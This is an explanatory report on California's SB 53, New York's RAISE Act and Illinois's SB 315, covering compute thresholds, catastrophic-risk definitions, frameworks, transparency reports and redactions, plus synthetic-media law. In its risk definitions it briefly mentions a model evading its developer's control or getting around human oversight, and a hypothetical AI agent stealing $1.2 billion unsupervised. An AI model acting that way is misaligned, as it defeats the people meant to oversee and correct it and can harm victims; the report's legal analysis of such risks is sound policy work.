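# US State Laws on Frontier AI Safety Reporting and Synthetic Media

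## Background to the state laws and their terms

Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. These laws require the companies that build such models to publish plans for preventing disasters and to report dangerous incidents to the state. Other state laws cover synthetic media, which is computer-generated pictures, sound and video. New York, California, Tennessee, Illinois and other states regulate copies of real people's voices and faces, and New York requires advertisers to disclose when a performer is computer-generated.

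State laws on frontier AI safety and those on synthetic media rarely overlap. One small exception is in Illinois, where the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a frontier law, takes its definition of artificial intelligence from the state's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act. The two kinds of law differ most in how much outsiders can find out for themselves. Anyone can hear a cloned voice, but hardly anyone outside a few companies can test whether an unreleased model would help somebody make a pathogen.

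### Frontier models and the evidence about them

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad body of data so that it can do many different tasks. A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable of these. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way, and its examples from March 2025 include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0. The three state laws use a stricter definition, based on computing instead of ability. They define a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A model can be among the most capable and still not meet the legal definition, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance out of less computing.

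A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. If it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, it is a large frontier developer and has most of the duties. The duties concern catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

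Few companies can afford to train leading AI models. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used for training grows about fourfold a year. These companies also test the models before release, keep the unreleased versions on their own machines and see how customers use the product. Much of what outsiders knew in 2025 about AI and weapons therefore came from company publications. In April of that year, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

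This openness was uneven. Bommasani and colleagues rely on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave major developers average scores of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release.

### From SB 1047 to SB 315

The first serious attempt at a frontier law, California state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, failed. It would have regulated what developers did as well as what they disclosed. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm from models under their direct control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the provisions that drew the most opposition. Developers would have had to put safeguards in place before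 training began, including the means to shut a model down completely. They would also have faced annual outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of where and how the model was used. He agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted. In a statement from his office, Wiener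 replied that the industry's voluntary promises "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

Newsom had asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how the state should govern frontier AI. The resulting California Report on Frontier AI Policy takes no position on any particular bill. Its central principle is "trust but verify". It argues that policy should draw on developers' knowledge because they understand their models best, but that someone independent must be able to check their claims. The report recommends public disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

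The reasoning relies heavily on the history of tobacco. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the harm. The first federal warning, in 1966, was a single line on the packet. Bommasani and colleagues expressly decline to attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have published safety plans voluntarily. The comparison shows only that a company with a product to sell and private knowledge of its dangers is a poor sole source of information about them.

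Wiener took up the report's advice the following month, when he rewrote a new bill, SB 53, around transparency, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, rests on three instruments that New York and Illinois later copied:

- A **frontier AI framework** is the published document in which a large frontier developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk.
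- A **transparency report** is the document that any frontier developer must publish when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model.
- A **critical safety incident** is an event that a frontier developer must report to the state. One example is a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or injury.

SB 53 dropped almost everything that had made SB 1047 contentious, including the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the audits. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. SB 53 still singles out models by their size, a feature Newsom had criticised in SB 1047, but he signed it. The legislature conceded in the statute's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic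 risks in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

The legislature first passed a stricter version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will promptly pass a second one amending it, and Hochul used this to bargain. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts that she reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its whole text with California's, before she and the sponsor,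 Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise. The final act takes much of its wording from California's law and drops the ban on deployment, but keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which repeats most of the same text and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. By then there was little opposition. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, that the House passed it unanimously and that five senators voted against it. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US market for AI, and they present the matching laws as a de facto national standard.

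| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Newsom |
| June 12, 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act | Berman and Oberfield |
| June 17, 2025 | The California Report appears in final form | Bommasani and colleagues |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, in force from January 2026 | AGORA |
| December 19, 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act on condition of amendments | Berman and Oberfield, MultiState |
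| March 27, 2026 | Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act | see below |
| July 6, 2026 | Governor JB Pritzker signs SB 315 | Dougherty |
| January 1, 2027 | The RAISE Act and the first duties under SB 315 take effect | see below |
| January 1, 2028 | SB 315's framework and audit duties begin | Illinois General Assembly |

The law firm Davis Polk (2026) gives the dates for the amended RAISE Act, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives 2027 as the start for SB 315.

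### Why disclosure and not licensing

Under a licensing system, a company would have to satisfy a regulator that a frontier model was safe before releasing it, somewhat as with a new drug. SB 53's findings do not mention licensing, so the case against it is partly inferred. A regulator who grants licences needs a reliable test of safety, and Bommasani and colleagues judged in 2025 that methods for evaluating models were still "nascent and ad hoc". They also describe what an international panel of experts called the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait, it may be too late to act. Compulsory disclosure eases the dilemma because it burdens developers less than a ban would and produces evidence that a later legislature could use in deciding to go further.

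AGORA gives two more practical reasons. The leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a mandate would mostly standardise existing practice, and legislators wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. Politics mattered at least as much. Newsom and Hochul each rejected a bill that would have constrained what developers could build or release, then signed one that focused on disclosure.

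The laws also require a large frontier developer to comply with the framework it publishes, which makes a voluntary promise of the kind Wiener distrusted legally binding. But the company writes the framework itself, and a cautious lawyer will keep its commitments modest. SB 53 also does little to implement the "verify" half of the California Report's principle. It requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to hire any.

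### Copied people and invented people

Bommasani and colleagues list scams, including those that use cloned voices, among the AI harms with clear and established evidence. They list AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control among those for which the evidence, as of 2025, was growing but unclear. Legislators who write rules on synthetic media therefore have less need to make developers disclose non-public information, and their rules mostly concern consent and labelling.

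A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a real, identifiable person's voice or likeness. If a record producer uses software to make a new song in a living singer's voice, the vocal is a digital replica. A synthetic performer is a computer-made human figure that appears to perform but is not recognizable as any real person, such as a woman invented by an image generator for a skin-cream advertisement. The singer can complain that somebody took her voice, but nobody can make that complaint about the woman in the advertisement, where the worry is that viewers will think she is a real person who has used the cream.

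The right of publicity, the older legal protection against copying a person, lets people control commercial use of their name, voice or likeness under state law. In a typical case, an actor sues a company that printed their face on a product without permission. The right suited a time when a convincing imitation required a hired impersonator or a studio. Imitations were rare, most of the people imitated were famous, and the advertiser who had paid for the work was easy to find.

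Cheap cloning software upset each of these assumptions. It can now imitate a voice from a short recording, so a schoolteacher's voice is as easy to copy as a film star's. A copy made for fraud or a cruel joke may not sell anything, so a right that covers only commercial use would not apply. Different people may make the software, create the recording and host it online, and an old statute may not settle which of them is responsible. Performers also face a problem with contracts, because a broad clause that lets a studio reuse a performance can have very different consequences once the studio can generate new performances from it.

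Some states also regulate provenance data, which is information attached to or hidden in a file that shows how the file was made and whether AI was used. One example is an invisible watermark in a generated picture. Provenance data can help a viewer recognise both the cloned singer and the invented model as AI-generated, but it does not show whether the singer agreed to be cloned.

### How a state statute works

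A state statute binds people and companies within the state's reach once the legislature has passed it and the governor has signed it. The attorney general, the state's top lawyer, is the main enforcer of the frontier laws and can ask a court to impose a civil penalty. A civil penalty is money that the violator pays to the state. It involves no prison term or criminal conviction, and it does not compensate anyone who was hurt.

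Compensation usually requires a private right to sue, which lets an injured person go to court without waiting for an official to act. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that it creates no such right, and SB 315 contains a similar clause. Both leave other law unchanged, so a victim of an AI disaster could still try an ordinary claim such as negligence. Under the right of publicity, by contrast, the person whose face or voice was used without permission normally brings the case.

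Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower one's. According to Plural Policy (2025), SB 53 preempts city and county rules, adopted since the start of 2025, on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Federal law can displace state law in the same way, even when the federal law is weaker. Bommasani and colleagues recount that this happened with tobacco, where weaker federal regulation preempted the states' attempts to respond to the harm. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws.

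## Which developers, models and risks the frontier laws cover

Two states copied the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), so all three frontier laws apply the same four-step test in nearly the same way. The model must be a foundation model, its training must have used enough computing power, and the company must have trained it. The company's revenue then determines how many duties it has.

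### The coverage test, step by step

Under these laws, a foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude qualify, but a weather-forecasting model does not, however much computing its training took. A model trained only on genetic sequences would probably fall outside the laws too, even if it could help somebody design a pathogen. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 about small specialised models therefore also applies to these laws.

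The next step is the computing threshold of more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual calculations such as additions and multiplications. Developers rarely publish their totals, but a standard formula gives an estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is there because training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

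6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

This model falls 10% short of the threshold. The developer might then use another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards good results. The statutes count "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", so the total would rise to 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model. Developers have to keep a running total because an update can bring an older model under the law.

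California and New York treat someone as a frontier developer only if they have "used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. A company that plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day, before its model has passed the threshold. The Illinois definition omits intention and covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. A court would probably reach the same result there, but a company partway through training could argue that its model has not yet passed the threshold. A bank that only runs its customer service on another company's model is not a frontier developer in any of the three states.

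The last step is to check whether the combined gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates passes the $500 million threshold for large frontier developers. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or share an owner with it. Revenue from any business counts, so an AI laboratory owned by a supermarket chain could be large before it had sold anything. An independent startup that has raised $5 billion from investors but has few customers is not large, because investment is not revenue.

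### Duties for all developers and for large ones

| Duty | Who has it | States |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new or substantially changed frontier model | Every frontier developer | All three |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | All three |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | All three |
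| Refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers | Every frontier developer | California, Illinois |
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | All three |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | Large frontier developers | All three |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use of models | Large frontier developers | All three |
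| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs | Large frontier developers | New York, Illinois |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large frontier developers | Illinois |

The main penalty clause in each statute applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law, but the attorney general cannot fine it under that clause.

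### Fine-tuned and distilled models

The statutes are less clear when two companies work on the same model. Suppose one company releases a model that took 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train, and another downloads it and trains it further with another 10^25, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. The definition of a frontier model includes the original training run and does not expressly require one company to have done all the training, so the modified model seems to qualify.

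The second company's status as a frontier developer is less clear. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing to meet the threshold, and this company used only a tenth of that amount. But the rule for measuring the threshold includes the original training run, so the company may be allowed, or required, to count computing it did not do itself.

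The question matters more when the original model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. On a broad reading, a ten-person startup that fine-tuned such a model for an afternoon would become a frontier developer. That is hard to reconcile with the California Legislature's stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But the act also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which include informing the public about serious risks.

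Distillation, or training a small model on a large one's outputs, can give the small model much of the large one's ability at far lower cost. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed covered some distilled models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the minimum cost for coverage at $5 million.

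The final laws contain no clause on distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on examples written by a large one. The computing used to train the small model counts towards the threshold, but the computing used to train the large model probably does not, because the developer has built a new model rather than modified the old one. It is unclear whether the computing that the large model used to write the examples counts.

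### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The frontier AI framework and the risk assessments are about catastrophic risk, so the definition sets limits on what a developer has to examine. It has the following parts, and a risk must satisfy all of them:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- It comes from the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. "Storage" extends the definition to a model that somebody steals from the developer's servers.
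- The developer's activity will "materially contribute" to the harm, though it need not be the only cause.
- The harm is large enough: over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion. Property can be intangible.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or, for a human, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

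The required link between the developer and the harm is looser than New York's legislature first proposed. An earlier version of the RAISE Act required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum.

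The definition excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, such as in a chemistry textbook. Information available only from another foundation model does not qualify for this exclusion. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

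The statutes count deaths and serious injuries together toward a threshold of more than 50 people. Suppose a terrorist group makes a nerve agent with expert help from a frontier model and releases it in a railway station, killing 40 people. The attack would meet the threshold if at least 11 survivors were seriously injured. Because the definition also concerns risk, a developer assessing the model beforehand should have treated such an attack as a catastrophic risk if it could foreseeably have killed hundreds at rush hour, whatever the eventual toll.

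The definition would cover the risk of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breaking into a bank and stealing $1.2 billion without human supervision. The same theft would not count if a human criminal had chosen the target and approved each step, because there would have been meaningful human oversight and the model would have stayed under its user's control. It also would not count if the agent stole $300 million and the bank's shares then lost $5 billion in value.

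The definition leaves a considerable gap by excluding hacking directed by humans. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, warned that AI lowers the technical barriers for attackers, including those backed by foreign states. An attack that people closely direct can fall outside the definition even if it shuts down a power grid.

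Ordinary mistakes also fall outside the definition. If hospitals used a frontier model to set drug doses and an error killed 200 patients over a month, the deaths would probably count as many incidents instead of one, and a dosing error is not one of the listed acts. The comparison with human crimes is also hard to apply, because murder and theft usually depend on what a person intended, and the statutes do not explain how a court should judge a model's intentions.

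### How the three states differ

| Point | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the model | No express limit | Developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | No general limit |
| Academic research | No exemption | Exemption for accredited New York colleges and universities | No exemption |
| Unfinished training runs | Covers developers who intend to pass the threshold | Same as California | No words on intention |
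| Sharing a model with outsiders | Not deployment if mainly for development or evaluation | Same as California | Not deployment if mainly for research, development or evaluation |

New York's location limit probably excludes few major models, since a model that people in New York can use online is operating partly in the state. California's law has no such limit, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that it may therefore reach developers elsewhere. Illinois bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until they have filed a disclosure statement. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the Illinois law's other duties do not depend on any stated level of activity in the state.

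The academic exemption is also narrow, applying only to the extent that a college is doing academic research on AI models, and it does not mention colleges outside New York. The New York State Senate's text also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a research computing project. In New York and Illinois, the definition of a "person" ends with nongovernmental organisations, so a government agency that trained its own model would seem to fall outside both laws.

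The original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The March 2026 amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. A startup that had spent $300 million on training and earned $50 million in revenue would have counted as a large developer under the original test, but would not under the new one. Morrison Foerster describes the amendment as narrowing the group of large developers.

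California's threshold also changed. SB 1047 would have covered models that took 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September the revenue figure was $500 million, one of several changes made because of opponents' concerns, according to the committee's later analysis.

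### Which companies the laws cover in late 2026

No state had published a list of covered companies when New York opened registration for large frontier developers on November 10, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any companies. News reports instead infer them from the thresholds. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic, and 張's Chinese-language report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026) adds Google DeepMind and Meta. In Illinois, the sponsor's announcement, Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*, gives the developers of ChatGPT and Claude as examples.

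These four companies very likely qualify as large frontier developers. Google and Meta earn far more than $500 million a year, and all four train very large models. It is less certain which other companies qualify, because outsiders seldom know how much computing a training run used. New York and Illinois must each publish a list of the large frontier developers that file disclosure statements, which should show which of the biggest companies qualify. Smaller frontier developers do not have to file, so they will not appear on either list.

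### The argument over thresholds

The best argument for a computing threshold is that a developer can calculate how much computing a training run will need before it starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. Computing power is also a rough guide to ability. According to the committee's analysis, progress in AI has come mostly from using more resources in training, so the most advanced models are generally those that needed the most computing. Davis Polk (2025) likewise describes the threshold as a proxy for a model's sophistication and therefore its risk.

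Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, call computing thresholds "an excellent initial filter" but want legislators to combine them with exemptions, tiered duties and tests of a model's capabilities. The state laws have tiered duties, and New York has exemptions, but none uses capability tests to decide which models to cover.

Using the same threshold across governments also has some value. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* observes that 10^26 matches the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warns that companies will struggle to comply if many states write their own definitions. Its example is a Michigan bill with no computing threshold, which would cover anyone who had spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million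 on a single model. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold ten times lower than the American states'.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that the law may cover more models as computing gets cheaper and investment grows. If the computing used in training grows fourfold a year, the rate that Bommasani and colleagues cite, a company whose largest run uses 10^25 operations today will pass 10^26 in about 20 months.

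More efficient training lets capable models stay below the legal computing threshold. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warns that better algorithms and distillation could make computing thresholds obsolete. The committee's examples of frontier models include R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported that the model underlying R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or a thirtieth of the legal threshold. R1 would reach the threshold only if its later reinforcement learning used far more computing than the original training.

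Revenue is easier to check, since companies keep accounts, and a revenue test places the most expensive duties on companies that can afford them. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded startup with no product on sale could train the most capable model in the world and have to publish only a basic transparency report.

The computing threshold looks easier to fix than the revenue threshold. A legislature could lower the computing threshold to 10^25 without adding much work for small developers, because the expensive duties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. Lowering the revenue threshold would require startups to write frameworks and assess risks, a burden California's legislators were trying to avoid.

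### California's yearly review

California requires its Department of Technology to review three definitions every year: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The first report is due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider:

- thresholds in federal law and international standards
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them
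- how simple the definitions are to apply
- whether outsiders can check who meets them

If federal law adopts a definition, the department must align its recommendations with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. Developers can readily tell in advance whether the present computing threshold will cover them, but outsiders have difficulty checking.

The California Department of Technology took public comments through an online form until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports listed the department's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* but showed no report on file.

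The department can only recommend changes. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but under the final act the legislature has to adopt any update, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. This keeps the decision with elected members but slows updates. A recommendation made in January 2027 would still have to pass as a bill while developers kept training larger models.

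New York and Illinois have no equivalent review devoted to the definitions, although their agencies can recommend amendments in yearly reports that begin in 2028 and 2029. New York's office can also write rules to implement the RAISE Act, but it probably cannot use them to change a number fixed in the statute. If California changes its threshold and the other two states keep theirs, the same model could count as a frontier model in one state and be unregulated in another.

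## What developers must publish about safety

Large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which covers all of their frontier models and stays in force from year to year, and a transparency report with each release. The three laws also ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether in the required documents or elsewhere.

### The frontier AI framework

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write a framework, post it prominently on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The California Legislature requires the framework to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

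1. bringing national standards, international standards and agreed industry practice into the framework
2. setting the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards in response to the test results
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
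6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a thief would need to run a copy
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all of this out
10. managing the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

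The act works by requiring each company to comply with whatever it has written about safety. It does not limit how dangerous a model may be or prescribe any particular test or safeguard.

Suppose one company promises that outside experts will try to break its safeguards before it releases any model able to help with biological weapons, while another says only that it will carry out the evaluations it considers appropriate. Both have described their approach, but if each releases such a model without outside testing, only the first has broken the law.

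Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thinks the act sets a very low minimum, describing it as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, is more favourable. It repeats the California Report's case for relying on companies' expertise while requiring them to disclose evidence. But because a vague framework produces little evidence, much depends on a choice the study lists as still open, which is how detailed California will require frameworks to be.

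The New York State Senate's text covers the same ten matters but requires somewhat more, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A vague paragraph on third-party testing might be enough in California but not in New York. Companies will probably write one framework for all three states, which would then have to be detailed enough for New York from January 2027.

### Changing or weakening a framework

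A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review can end with no change. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change, so the public may learn of it only afterwards.

SB 53 does not stop a company from weakening its framework. For example, a company that promised outside testing of its safeguards could delete that promise because a competitor had released a similar model without such tests. It would have to publish the new text and its reason for the change, but the act sets no standard for that reason and does not require an official to approve the change. The attorney general could then hold the company only to the weaker text for later releases.

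If a company released a model without the tests its framework promised, the attorney general could still act on that breach after the company weakened the framework. The company's justification for the change must also be honest, because it is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

It is less clear whether a company can rely on a change it has made but not yet published. The company must comply with the framework it publishes, so the old version probably binds it until the new one is online. Otherwise, a company could drop a promise on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and tell the public a month later.

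### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It can be as short as a page and does not have to cover safety testing.

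A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk it carried out under its framework
- the results
- how far third-party evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model

These summaries depend on the framework too. If the framework doesn't call for a particular test, the report has no result to summarise.

The company also has some control over when it must publish a report. The sixth item in its framework is how it decides that a model has been substantially modified. Developers now update their models often, so a company that sets a high threshold for this could improve a model several times without publishing a new risk assessment. A model that the company never releases needs no transparency report, however capable it is, but the company must send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of risks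 from internal use.

A developer can put the required information in a system card or model card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. OpenAI's system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, covers model-specific safety training and product controls, such as letting users choose which websites the coding agent can open. A card can contain far more than the law requires, which helps specialists but can make it hard to tell which parts are mandatory.

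New York's requirements for the report are the same as California's. Illinois also requires large developers to provide the risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The Illinois General Assembly says the purpose is to help people verify claims about models. The act does not prescribe a common structure, so two companies could comply with files that are difficult to compare. A common structure would let researchers compare results across many releases without copying figures by hand.

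### When the Illinois duties begin

Law firms differ on when duties under the Illinois act begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* lists transparency reports among the duties "beginning January 1, 2028". Greenberg Traurig writes that "many substantive compliance obligations" begin in 2028. Wilson Sonsini reads the act as delaying only the framework and the audits, with most other provisions starting in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also dates the framework to 2028 and mentions no delayed start for transparency reports.

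The text of Illinois's SB 315 supports Wilson Sonsini. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its subsections on frameworks and audits each open with a 2028 date, but the subsection on transparency reports has no such date. Davis Wright Tremaine's list also includes the ownership disclosure statement, which the firm dates to 2027 elsewhere in the same article, so the list is probably loosely worded.

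| Illinois publication duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report | January 1, 2027 |
| Add machine-readable summaries of risk assessments (large developers) | January 1, 2027 |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements | January 1, 2027 |
| Explain redactions and keep the full text | January 1, 2027 |
| Write, publish and follow a framework (large developers) | January 1, 2028 |
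| Review the framework yearly and justify material changes (large developers) | In practice, January 1, 2028 |

In 2027, a large developer must summarise the assessments it made under its framework, although Illinois does not require it to have a framework until 2028. The act defines a framework simply as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the framework a company has already written for California fits that definition. A company would therefore have a weak argument that it has nothing to summarise until 2028.

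### Redactions

All three states have the same redaction rules. A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

Some of these redactions are easy to defend. For example, a full account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen would itself be dangerous. Redactions that protect trade secrets are harder to defend, because the evidence that best shows how capable a model is may also be the most useful to a competitor. The developer makes the initial decision about what to redact and needs nobody's approval before publishing. Readers who see only a general description of the missing text have little basis for challenging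 a redaction, although Illinois will let auditors see the unredacted versions.

A recent outside assessment of Anthropic shows how much redaction can remove. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and kept the right to redact what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

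SB 53's redaction rules did not apply to that document, since they cover what a developer publishes to comply with the act. But a developer could plausibly call the same kind of information a trade secret in a transparency report. METR had secured the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. SB 53 requires less, since a developer has to describe what it removed but doesn't have to explain how far its conclusions depend on it.

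### What companies have published

SB 53 requires companies to post their frameworks on their own websites and does not create a central register. Several large developers had safety policies before the act took effect, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company can try to limit which promises the state can enforce by keeping the two documents separate, but this might fail because the statutory definition of a framework is broad enough to include a voluntary policy.

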